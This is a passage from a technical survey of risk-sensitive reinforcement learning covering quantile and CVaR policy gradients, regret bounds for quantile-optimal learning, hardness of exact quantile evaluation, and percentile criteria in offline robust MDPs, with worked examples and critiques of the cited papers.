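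The researchers trained five algorithms at the 0.25 level, with five runs each. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient for the average, and PPO learned nothing. QPO and QPPO learned to pick the smallest number much more often and clearly raised the quantile. QPPO learned faster and was more consistent between runs. SPSA, a general-purpose method that perturbs all the parameters at random and compares the results, barely improved at the same learning rate and improved only slowly at a rate 50 times higher. In a harder version with five numbers from 0.1 to 0.5 and larger networks, QPPO's lead over QPO and SPSA grew.

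The failure of PPO and REINFORCE is little evidence about their general quality, since the task gives them nothing to optimise. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn from the quantile signal alone, but it doesn't test whether QPO can find the more complicated policies that a quantile sometimes requires. Jiang and colleagues describe always picking the smallest number as optimal, but that holds only for an agent that can't remember its rewards. With one step left, an agent that knows it is more than 1 below its target would do better to pick the 9, because picking the 1 is certain to leave it short. Jiang and colleagues also compared QPPO with PPO on investment and inventory problems, where the two objectives conflict less.

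### When only the worst episodes count

Without a baseline, QPO wastes data in the same way as the standard policy gradient for CVaR. The CVaR gradient comes from a batch of $N$ episodes and weights each bad one by its distance below $\hat q$, the quantile estimated from their returns:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{R_i \le \hat q\}\,(R_i - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

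With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, only the two worst returns qualify. The second-worst is the estimated 10th percentile, so its weight is 0 and the worst episode alone determines the update. Learning stops when the worst returns are all equal, because every weight is then 0. QPO avoids this problem because its weights don't depend on the size of the shortfall.

Luo and Delage make CVaR training more efficient by adding a quantile gradient that learns from every step. Their objective is

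$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big]$$

where β is a level drawn uniformly between 0 and α. The second term is just CVaR written as an average of quantiles, so the weight ω doesn't change what the agent optimises, only how it estimates the gradient.

For the first term, they use the standard estimator. For the second, they train another network to predict the quantiles $v(s,\beta)$ of the remaining return from each state. They draw a starting level for each episode and update it after every reward, much as VaR-Q-learning does. In its simplest form, the score of an action taken at level $\alpha_t$ is

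$$A_t = \alpha_t - P_u\big(r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1}, u) < v(s_t, \alpha_t)\big)$$

with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The score compares the allowed failure rate with the predicted one. Suppose the current level is 0.1 and the predicted quantile at that level is 20. If 30% of the predicted outcomes after the action fall short of 20, the action scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and becomes less likely. If none do, it scores +0.1 and becomes more likely. Actions in successful episodes thus teach the agent something too. The level serves only to score actions during training, and the finished policy needs nothing but the current state.

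Rare bad episodes add less noise to this gradient, but errors in the predicted quantiles bias it. Luo and Delage prove that, given its own correct quantiles, the best policy of this kind maximises the expected score. They leave open whether training from an arbitrary starting point reaches that policy. If ω shrinks to 0 during training, the method becomes ordinary CVaR training and converges under the same conditions.

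Luo and Delage tested their method on three tasks, with ten seeds each and 20 episodes per update. In one, a maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. The shortest route crosses a square whose reward also averages −1 but has a standard deviation of 30, so at α = 0.1 a longer detour is better. Their method quickly learned to take the detour. The standard CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy, which they attribute to ties among the worst returns early in training. Return capping, which cuts off returns above a target level so that every episode can contribute, achieved high returns but didn't learn to take the detour on every seed.

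The other two tasks used α = 0.2. In a simulated moon landing, landing on the right half of the ground added a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Only Luo and Delage's method learned to land on the left nearly every time, and it also had the highest CVaR. In the third task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and earned 1 per step for up to 300 steps, but positions beyond a certain point added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every step. An agent that spends all 300 steps there averages a return of 300, but its CVaR at 0.2 is only about 58. The standard CVaR gradient learned to avoid the noise but was slow, and two faster methods didn't avoid it reliably. The combined method learned quickly and avoided the noise reliably.

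These tests are good evidence that the added gradient speeds up learning. The landing and balancing tasks are easier than many practical problems in one respect, because the noise averages 0 and an agent can avoid it with little or no loss of average return.

### Weighting every episode by its rank

Another way to use good episodes is to weight them by rank. In the method of Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, the designer chooses a group size $k$ and a weight $w_j$ for each rank, and the agent maximises the expected weighted sum of $k$ sorted returns:

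$$J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^k w_j R_{(j)}\Big], \qquad R_{(1)} \le \dots \le R_{(k)}$$

Putting all the weight on one low rank approximates a low quantile, and spreading it over the lowest ranks approximates CVaR. From a batch of $N > k$ episodes, OrderGrad estimates the gradient as

$$\hat g = \frac{k}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

The score $a_i$ is the weighted sum's average across all groups of $k$ episodes that include episode $i$, minus its average across all groups of $k$ that exclude episode $i$.

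For example, three episodes with returns of 0, 70 and 100 form three groups of two. If all the weight is on the lower return, each episode's score is the average minimum of the groups that include it minus the average minimum of the groups that don't. Both groups that include the 0 have a minimum of 0, and the group without it has a minimum of 70, so its score is −70. The two groups that include the 70 have minimums of 0 and 70, which average 35, and the group without it has a minimum of 0, so its score is +35. The same calculation gives +35 for the 100, so all three episodes contribute to the update. Sorting the returns and applying fixed weights gives the same scores without listing the groups, and takes about a millisecond for a batch of 10,000.

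Parmas and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for $J_k$, which only approximates the quantile or the CVaR. The $j$-th lowest of $k$ returns lies at a level of about $j/(k+1)$ on average, and its expected value is a weighted average of the quantiles around that level. In a test with normally distributed samples and a known CVaR gradient at the 0.2 level, a larger $k$ reduced bias but increased variance.

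For a quantile, the blending can change which policy the agent chooses. The second-lowest of 19 returns is at level 2/20 = 0.1. Its expected value is about 63 for policy B and −415 for policy C, because C has a 46% chance of failing at least twice in 19 episodes. With this $k$, the agent would choose B, although C has the higher 10th percentile. With the 200th-lowest of 1,999 returns, also at level 0.1, the expected values are about 70 for B and 74 for C, so the agent would choose C. A small $k$ therefore approximates the quantile poorly, but the error makes the agent avoid disasters whose probability is slightly below α.

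Parmas and colleagues' main test of tail risk is a simulated investment problem with three risky assets and a limited amount of cash. One asset has a very high yield, but in 10% of training episodes it crashes by 50% to 70%, while another asset rises. The researchers trained a simple linear policy on the worst 20% of outcomes, with groups of 128 in batches of 256. They then tested it with crashes in 35% of episodes, using 1,280 episodes from five seeds:

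| | Trained on the average | Trained with OrderGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| 10th percentile of return | −35% | +5% |
| Episodes that lose money | 35.3% | 0.5% |
| Wealth in the high-yield asset | 70.2% | 16.0% |

The improvement in the tail is large, but the researchers designed the problem to produce it, and tested with crashes 3.5 times as frequent as in training. The choice of CVaR also matters, because crashes occur in only 10% of training episodes and the 20th percentile would barely have reflected how severe they were. The implementation also divides the scores by their standard deviation in each batch, so the proof of unbiasedness doesn't strictly cover it.

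OrderGrad can also favour high ranks. Parmas and colleagues combined it with PPO and a learned value network, and averaged the top nine of ten ranks. Over ten seeds, this scored better than ordinary PPO on three small Atari-style games. They also applied OrderGrad to language models.

### When the tail is too thin to sample

Reweighting doesn't help if the batch contains hardly any bad episodes. At α = 0.001, even 50,000 episodes include only about 50 from the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) compensates for the scarce tail data with extreme value theory, which describes the typical shape of distributions far from their centre.

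They work with losses, so high values are bad. Above a sufficiently high threshold $u$, the excess losses of many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means more extreme losses. The method estimates both from the mean and variance of the losses above $u$, then calculates the average of the worst share α of losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Big], \qquad s = \frac{P(\text{loss} > u)}{\alpha}$$

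For example, suppose 5% of losses exceed u = 10, with σ = 2 and ξ = 0.4. At α = 0.001, $s$ is 50 and the estimated CVaR is about 45. The same fit gives a quantile, $u + \sigma(s^\xi - 1)/\xi$, of about 29. Both estimates use 50 times as many observations as the worst 0.1% would provide, which reduces their variance, but they depend heavily on the fitted shape. If ξ were 0.3, the estimated CVaR would drop from 45 to 34.

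Pérez Mendoza and Godin show that the estimate converges to the true CVaR if the losses above the threshold follow the Pareto shape exactly. If they don't, more data at the same threshold won't remove the error. An automatic statistical test picks the threshold, but passing it doesn't prove that the losses follow that shape. If no threshold passes, the method averages the worst observed losses instead.

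To train a neural network, the method differentiates the formula through the simulated losses, holding the threshold fixed. An earlier approach had to re-evaluate the objective after changing each parameter in turn, which is impractical for a large network. The new method is much faster, but it needs a simulator whose losses are differentiable in the policy's parameters, whereas QPO needs only the returns.

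In a first test with two parameters and a known optimum at (2, −1), the method reached about (1.99, −0.99) after 100 iterations. Plain CVaR training followed a similar path. The main test was hedging an option. The agent traded a stock daily for 63 days to offset what it might owe on a call option, with the stock at 100 and the option paying out only above 140. The stock occasionally jumped by around 50%, in roughly one path out of 40. Both training methods minimised CVaR at α = 0.001 with the same network and data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then measured the hedging losses on 100,000 ordinary paths, and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the highest option payouts:

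| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, plain CVaR | Ordinary paths, extrapolated tail | Extreme paths, plain CVaR | Extreme paths, extrapolated tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Extrapolation made almost no difference on ordinary paths. On extreme paths, it cut the average loss by about 43%, and its advantage persisted with anywhere from 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. The researchers warn that this does not mean overall risk fell by the same amount.

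A separate comparison supports that warning. Both methods were trained to minimise CVaR. Over four training runs, the extrapolating method reduced CVaR on validation paths faster during the first 15 or so passes through the data, and its results varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaR. The extreme paths are those with the largest option payouts, not necessarily those on which a hedged portfolio loses most. There is therefore stronger evidence that extrapolation makes training faster and steadier and helps with large jumps in the stock than that it ultimately achieves a lower CVaR.

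## How hard is it to learn a quantile-optimal policy in an unknown environment?

The training methods described so far let the agent run as many episodes as it needs. Outside a simulator, every episode under a poor policy has real consequences, so it matters how quickly the agent can find a good one. Finding one can take far longer when the goal is to optimise a quantile rather than an average, because a quantile can depend on a tiny difference in probability.

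### A small error and a large jump

Suppose two machines each return 0 when they fail and 100 otherwise. One fails in 9% of episodes and the other in 11%. Their average returns are 91 and 89, but their 10th percentiles are 100 and 0. If the agent estimates the better machine's failure rate as 10% instead of 9%, its estimate of the average is off by 1, but its estimate of the 10th percentile is off by 100.

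An agent's estimate of its failure rate improves slowly with more data. To be 95% sure whether the rate is above or below 10%, the agent needs roughly 2,400 episodes if the true rate is one percentage point away from 10%, and about 240,000 if it is 0.1 percentage points away.

### Regret and optimism

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret. If the agent uses policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$ and $q^*$ is the best attainable α-quantile, the regret over $T$ episodes is

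$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,q^* - q_\alpha(R^{\pi_t})\,\big]$$

An agent that uses the worse machine in 500 of its first 2,000 episodes has a quantile regret of 50,000 but a regret in average return of only 1,000. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

A common way to keep regret low is optimism. The agent keeps a set of all the environments consistent with its data, finds the policy that would do best in the most favourable of them, and plays it. If the real environment is that favourable, the agent does well; otherwise, the episode provides data that helps rule out the mistaken one. For the average return, an optimistic algorithm called UCBVI has a regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ or better, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. The analysis relies on small errors in the probabilities causing only small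 errors in the average, which add up from step to step. The two machines show that small errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in a quantile.

In November 2025, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, proposed an optimistic algorithm for quantiles, UCB-QRL. Their regret bound is of order

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\kappa}\Big)^{H} H\sqrt{SATH}$$

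up to logarithms. The margin κ is the smallest probability of any single value that the remaining return can take, over all states, actions and policies. With κ = 0.1 and ten steps, the first factor is about 10 trillion. A conference version with the same title, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), repeats the bound.

The proof has a gap because it uses a lemma that does not always hold. The lemma is that a quantile moves by at most 2/κ times the average distance that the returns have to shift. Suppose a machine returns 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and its failure rate rises from 9.99% to 10%. The average shift is 0.01 and κ is about 0.1, so by the lemma the 10th percentile should change by at most about 0.2, but it falls from 100 to 0. The lemma holds when α is well inside a range of levels with the same quantile, but not at the edge of one.

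UCB-QRL is also hard to use. Its planning step considers only environments with a margin of at least κ, so running it requires knowing κ. The researchers leave an efficient way to do this planning to future work. They suggest lowering κ whenever regret seems to grow in proportion to $T$, but regret can't be measured without knowing the best quantile.

### The lower-buffered quantile

In August 2026, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues replaced the quantile in the planning step with a smoother objective. The lower-buffered quantile is the average of the quantiles in an interval of width β just below α:

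$$Q_\alpha^\beta(R) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_{\alpha-\beta}^{\alpha} q_u(R)\,du, \qquad 0 < \beta \le \alpha$$

As β shrinks to 0 this becomes the α-quantile, and at β = α it is CVaR. In between, its value is never above the quantile and never below CVaR. For a machine that returns 0 or 100, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.02:

| Failure rate | 10th percentile | Lower-buffered quantile | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
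| 7% | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 8.5% | 100 | 75 | 15 |
| 9.5% | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sudden drop at 10% becomes a slope between 8% and 10%. In general, the lower-buffered quantile moves by at most 1/β times the average shift in the returns, so a wider buffer makes it more stable.

The buffer also takes in disasters that the plain quantile leaves out if their probability is above α − β. Policy C returns −1000 with probability 0.08 and 75 otherwise. Its value stays at 75 with a buffer of 0.02. With a buffer of 0.04, the disaster covers half of the interval and the value drops to about −463, while the safer policy B stays at 70.

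### UCB-BQRL

The resulting algorithm, UCB-BQRL, assumes that the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and that every episode starts in the same state. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions it has counted so far.
2. It forms the set of plausible environments. For a state and action that it has tried $n$ times at a given step, the probabilities may differ from the estimates by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
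3. It looks for the environment in this set, and the policy, that together give the highest lower-buffered quantile.
4. It plays that policy for one episode and updates the counts.

The buffer shrinks as the data accumulate, with $\beta_t = \alpha/\log(e+t)$. In the first episode, $t = 0$ and $\beta_0 = \alpha$, so the agent starts by planning for CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the buffer is about 0.013 after 2,000 episodes and 0.007 after a million.

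The researchers give an exact procedure, EVI-BQ, for the planning in step 3. It works backwards from the end of the episode and stores every distribution of remaining reward that some policy can achieve from each state. These lists become very long. For example, if the seller who sees offers between 0 and 24 rejects the second-last offer, they can still choose any subset of the 24 positive values to accept at the last decision, which already gives 16.8 million different distributions. EVI-BQ must also do this for every plausible environment, and there are usually infinitely many, so it is useful for the proofs but not as a practical planner.

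### How many episodes the theory calls for

The analysis depends on how close each policy comes to losing its current quantile:

$$\rho = \min_\pi \big[\,\alpha - P\big(R^\pi < q_\alpha(R^\pi)\big)\,\big]$$

For policy B at α = 0.1, the quantile is 70 and the chance of a lower return is 0.05, so the difference is 0.05. The difference is 0.02 for policy C and 0.1 for policy A, whose 10th percentile is 0. If these were the only policies, ρ would be 0.02. If the buffer is no wider than ρ, the lower-buffered quantile equals the ordinary quantile for every policy.

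Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that the regret of UCB-BQRL is, with high probability and up to logarithms, at most of order

$$e^{\alpha/\rho} + H^2\sqrt{SAT}$$

The exponential term covers the early episodes in which the buffer is still wider than ρ. At α = 0.1 there are about 150 such episodes if ρ is 0.02, 22,000 if it is 0.01, and 485 million if it is 0.005. The other term is the regret from having to estimate the probabilities. The researchers call one of its factors a constant, but that factor grows roughly as $\sqrt{S}$ when there are many states, so the regret bound is closer to proportional to $S$ than to $\sqrt{S}$.

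They also give a lower bound, which says that for any algorithm there is an environment where the expected regret is at least of order

$$\frac{H}{\rho}\sqrt{AT}$$

The environment in the proof resembles the two machines. The agent's first action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or to one that gives no reward. One special action leads to the no-reward state with probability α − ρ and the others do so with probability α + ρ, so the α-quantile is $H-1$ for the special action and 0 for the rest. The agent needs on the order of $A/\rho^2$ episodes to find the special action, and loses $H-1$ in every episode where it picks another one. The margin κ in this environment can be large however small ρ is, so the lower bound contradicts the bound for UCB-QRL.

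The new upper and lower bounds are also consistent, even though 1/ρ multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ only in the lower one. With the omitted logarithms included, the upper bound multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by log(T)/α, which reaches 1/ρ when $T$ is about $e^{\alpha/\rho}$. With fewer episodes, the exponential term alone exceeds $HT$, the largest possible regret, so the upper bound is uninformative.

The theorem states the lower bound for every $T$ above a multiple of $A/\rho^2$, but the proof works only for $T$ near that value. With many more episodes, a good algorithm identifies the special action and rarely picks another, so its regret grows only logarithmically. The proof does show that some environments require about $A/\rho^2$ episodes of learning.

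This is far fewer than $e^{\alpha/\rho}$ when ρ is small. With two actions, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.001, the two figures are about 2 million and more than $10^{43}$. Much of the difference arises because the buffer shrinks slowly. The researchers' general theorem allows any shrinking schedule. An agent that knew ρ could therefore set the buffer to ρ from the start, which would remove the exponential term and leave a bound of order $(H^2/\rho)\sqrt{SAT}$.

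ρ can be extremely small because the minimum is over all policies, even absurd ones. In the tested version of the seller's problem, the first offer is always 5 and nine random offers follow, so there are $25^9$ equally likely sequences. A policy could wait for the last offer and then refuse it after enough of these sequences to make the chance of no sale almost exactly 10%. This makes ρ about $10^{-13}$, so the exponential term is useless for this problem. Even the other term is about 20 million for 2,000 episodes at α = 0.1, but a sale is worth at most 1, so the regret can't exceed 2,000.

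### CVaR needs no such threshold

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) proved a lower bound on CVaR regret of order $\sqrt{SAT/\alpha}$ for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their optimistic algorithm, like Lim and Malik's method, gives the agent a target and minimises the average shortfall below it. It rounds rewards to a grid to keep the computation manageable. Its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if the returns have a probability density bounded away from zero. Without that condition, their upper bound scales with $1/\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$.

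Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition without changing the algorithm, using the fact that the average shortfall below the chosen target is at most α plus an estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance can't exceed its average, so it varies little when α is small. This holds even if a large share of episodes have exactly the same return. At α = 0.1, the main regret term is only about three times as large as for the average return.

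That term dominates Chen's bound only after about $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$ episodes, which is 2.7 billion for the seller's problem. So the CVaR guarantee isn't practical for small experiments either, but unlike the quantile bounds, it doesn't get worse when some policy's failure rate is close to α.

### Even evaluating a fixed policy can be hard

Even an agent that knows every probability may be unable to compute a quantile efficiently. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that computing an exact quantile is PP-hard, even for a fixed policy in an environment with two states and one action. PP is a class of yes-or-no problems about whether more than half of the possible random outcomes have some property. It includes every problem in the better-known class NP, so a fast general method for computing exact quantiles would also solve every NP problem quickly.

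The proof starts from a counting problem: given $n$ items with known weights, do at least $M$ of the $2^n$ subsets stay within a weight limit? Suppose the weights are 3, 5 and 6 and the limit is 8. Five of the eight subsets fit, with total weights of 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8.

If a fair coin flip determines at each step whether the reward is the next weight or zero, the return is the total weight of a random subset. At least five of the eight subsets fit within the limit of 8 exactly when the quantile of the return at level 4.5/8 is at most 8. The quantile is exactly 8, so at least five do fit. The average return is easy to compute because it is half the sum of the weights, but the quantile depends on how many subsets fall on each side of the limit.

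With small integer rewards, the problem is tractable because many subsets have the same total. Fifty items have about $10^{15}$ subsets, but if no weight exceeds 100, there are at most 5,001 different totals. A program can add one item at a time and keep one probability for each total. The hardness comes from rewards with many digits, because nearly every subset can then have its own total.

The hardness also comes from requiring an exact answer. The proof needs the quantile at a level specified to within about $1/2^n$, but a designer who only wants to know whether the failure rate is roughly 10% can estimate it by running the policy a few thousand times. The same result covers the lower-buffered quantile, so exact evaluation remains hard even though smoothing makes learning more stable.

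### DEEP-BQRL

Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian avoid estimating the environment altogether. Their algorithm, DEEP-BQRL, uses neural networks and makes three approximations:

1. It summarises the history by the current step, the state and the reward collected so far.
2. It represents the distribution of the remaining reward by a fixed number of quantiles, which several networks learn separately by quantile regression.
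3. It scores each action by the average of the learned quantiles between α − β and α, and picks the action with the highest score.

During training, the agent adds a bonus to actions on whose scores the networks disagree, so it explores where its estimates are least certain.

DEEP-BQRL can miss the best policy even with perfect networks because of its scoring rule. The network's input includes the reward so far, but the scores are based only on the rewards still to come, always at the same level α. In the coin example, the agent would therefore always take the sure 5, as the nested method does. The researchers acknowledge that the rule doesn't guarantee an optimal policy for the whole episode.

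They tested it on the seller's problem with 2,000 training episodes and three seeds, dividing the sale price by 24. The quantile gap in the table is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the current policy's quantile was below a reference value, leaving out exploration. The regret in average return is based on the rewards the agent collected while exploring.

| Method | Quantile gap, α = 0.1 | Quantile gap, α = 0.9 | Average-return regret, α = 0.1 | Average-return regret, α = 0.9 |
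|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-BQRL | 28 | 0.8 | 229 | 325 |
| DEEP-BQRL | 538 | 93 | 1,025 | 194 |
| PPO | 584 | 174 | 720 | 720 |
| TRPO | 855 | 221 | 686 | 686 |

DEEP-BQRL leads PPO by only about half a point per episode at the 0.1 level, on the original scale of 0 to 24. It also collected much less reward than PPO during training, although the researchers note that exploration may explain some of the difference. UCB-BQRL did far better on both measures. It used a simplified planner that considers six candidate environments and keeps one return distribution for each state and step, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it.

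The quantile gaps at the 0.1 level are misleading because the reference value is too low. The best attainable 10th percentile is 19, since at least one of the nine random offers is 19 or more with probability 91.5%. Finding the exact optimum takes a lot of computation, so Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues approximate it. When there are more than 4,000 combinations of later policies, their calculation keeps only the best continuation for each offer. In this problem, that amounts to picking the best quantile in each state, which gives a 10th percentile of only about 13. The DEEP-BQRL experiments appear to use the same reference, since both papers report the same gap for UCB-BQRL at the 0.9 level.

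The policy shown for UCB-BQRL at the 0.1 level confirms the problem. It accepts 14 or more at the first decision and lower values later, so its 10th percentile can't be above 15. That is at least 4 points below the best, which would produce a total gap of over 300 in 2,000 episodes, not 28.

A seller who maximises the average has a 10th percentile of 17 in this version of the problem, which is better than the displayed UCB-BQRL policy, even though UCB-BQRL is meant to optimise that percentile. The seller's policy would also have a recorded gap of 0, because the researchers count any policy above the reference as having no gap. UCBVI learned to maximise the average quickly, with a total regret in average return of about 16, but neither paper reports its quantile gap at the 0.1 level. The test therefore shows that UCB-BQRL learns faster than PPO and TRPO, but not that either quantile method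 improves the 10th percentile over maximising the average.

FrozenLake gives better evidence that DEEP-BQRL can learn at all, although its returns of 0 or 1 make it a poor test of risk aversion. At the 0.1 level, DEEP-BQRL ended with a success rate of 63%, while UCB-BQRL reached 71%. The final rates were 69% for DEEP-BQRL and 64% for UCB-BQRL at the 0.5 level, and 67% and 68% at the 0.9 level. At the 0.5 level, DEEP-BQRL's regret in average return was 666, compared with 404 for UCB-BQRL and 2,427 for PPO.

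Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian caution that both test problems are small enough for the model-based method, so the results don't show that DEEP-BQRL works on larger problems. They also didn't test how much the networks, the buffer and the exploration bonus each contribute, or how the results depend on the buffer width and the number of quantiles. They suggest Atari games as a next step.

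## What if the uncertainty is about the environment itself?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed batch of data. A hospital that derives a treatment policy from old patient records, for example, can't collect more data by trial and error without trying doubtful treatments on patients. The environment's probabilities can't be determined exactly from the records, so many models of the environment remain plausible. The agent can use a low percentile here too, by maximising the average return that its policy reaches in all but a share α of the plausible models.

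### Two machines and five models

Suppose a factory must choose between two machines. The old one is well documented and returns 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The new one returns the same amount every time, but the data leave five equally plausible models of it. In three of them the amount is 90, and in the other two it is 40.

| | Models 1 to 3 | Models 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine, average return | 70 | 70 |
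| Old machine, 0.25-quantile over episodes | 0 | 0 |
| New machine, average return | 90 | 40 |
| New machine, 0.25-quantile over episodes | 90 | 40 |

At α = 0.25, the quantile of episode returns favours the new machine whichever model is true, because the old one fails in 30% of episodes. The percentile criterion compares only average returns, and it favours the old machine. The old machine averages 70 in every model, so it scores 70. The new one averages 40 in two of the five models, which is more than the 25% the criterion disregards, so it scores 40.

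This ranking makes sense for someone who will run the machine many times. The old machine's failures then largely even out, but repetition doesn't narrow the new machine's gap between 90 and 40. For a single episode, though, the old machine's score of 70 doesn't show the 30% chance of getting nothing.

### The percentile criterion

To judge how plausible a model is, the agent needs a probability for each model. In the Bayesian approach, the designer starts with a prior, which gives each possible model a probability before any data arrive. The data then turn the prior into a posterior, in which models that predicted the data well have gained probability and the others have lost it.

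Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the following problem, where $M$ is a model drawn from the posterior:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_M\big(\mathbb{E}[G^\pi \mid M] \ge y\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The inner average is over the randomness within one model, and the outer probability is over models. Filar's older "percentile criterion" has the same name but was a quantile over the randomness within a model, so readers may confuse the two.

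According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard if either there is general uncertainty about the transition probabilities, or the transitions are known but the rewards have a general uncertain distribution.

One case they could solve exactly has known transitions and normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards. Let $x$ list how often a policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. The policy's average return is then the sum of the rewards weighted by $x$, which is also normally distributed. If the rewards have mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix Σ, its α-quantile is

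$$m^\top x - z_\alpha \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma\, x}$$

with $z_\alpha = 1.28$ at α = 0.1. For α below 0.5 this function has no misleading local peaks, and standard solvers for second-order cone programs find its maximum efficiently.

The formula also shows that randomising can help. Suppose the average benefits of two treatments are each estimated at 10 with a standard deviation of 5, independently of each other. If everyone gets the same treatment, the 10th percentile of the average benefit is 3.6. Tossing a coin for each patient raises it to 5.5, because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far too high. This reduces the risk of a low average across patients, but doesn't make any individual patient safer.

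For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor found an approximation that works when there is plenty of data. It assumes a Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for unknown probabilities because the update only requires adding the observed counts. Their method maximises an approximation of the policy's average return over the whole posterior. The loss, measured by the percentile criterion, is at most of order

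$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha N^*}}$$

where $N^*$ is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. The level α affects this bound but not the policy, which is the same for every α. With enough data the posterior is so narrow that the mean and the low percentiles nearly coincide. But if the records contain an action that nobody ever tried, $N^*$ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. The approximate objective can also have several local peaks, although general search methods found useful policies in practice.

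### Robust policies and uncertainty sets

The usual substitute is to choose a set of models and find the policy whose worst average return over that set is highest. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build the set from the observed history so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability 1 − α. The policy's worst average return over the set is then a lower bound on its average return in the true model, with confidence 1 − α.

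Planning is fast if the set is "rectangular", which means that an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. The value of a state is then

$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of allowed probabilities for the next state.

We can't take the worst case over every model that the posterior allows. Under a Dirichlet posterior, any transition could have a probability close to 1, however much data there is, so the worst case would be absurd. Designers therefore often use a credible region, a ball around the average model that holds most of the posterior probability. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows that such regions are still too large.

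In the paper's example, a single action leads to one of three final states with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with weights 10, 10 and 1, so the bad state has an average probability of about 0.05. The credible region for 80% confidence includes a model in which the bad state has probability 0.18, which gives a worst-case return of 0.025. The paper reports an actual 20th percentile return of 0.17, but an exact calculation gives about 0.15.

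The region is so wide mainly because the data leave the split between the two good states uncertain. That split doesn't affect the return, since both yield 0.25, but a symmetric ball lets the adversary use the same width to make the bad state more likely. The posterior gives only a 2% chance that the bad state's probability is 0.18 or more, so the designer asked for 80% confidence but got a result as conservative as 98% confidence would require.

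*Optimizing Percentile Criterion using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that the loss depends on how far the uncertainty set extends in the direction that changes the value. It reshaped the ball to reduce that extent, and Lobo and colleagues went further by not using a ball.

### The VaR Bellman operator

Their method takes a quantile across models in every state. Let $\tilde p$ be the uncertain probabilities of the next state and β a quantile level:

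$$v(s) = \max_a \mathrm{VaR}_\beta\Big[\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s')\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big)\Big]$$

The sum averages over chance within one model, and only then does the quantile compare the models. To compute it, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a large number of models from the posterior and sets all values to 0.
2. For each state and action, it calculates the average of the reward plus the discounted next value under every sampled model.
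3. It takes the β-quantile of these averages as the action's score. If five models give 90, 85, 80, 70 and 40, for example, the score at β = 0.25 is 70.
4. It sets the state's value to the best score and repeats from step 2 until the values stop changing.

Each round multiplies the distance to the final values by at most γ, so the procedure always converges. If the posterior is normal, the quantile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

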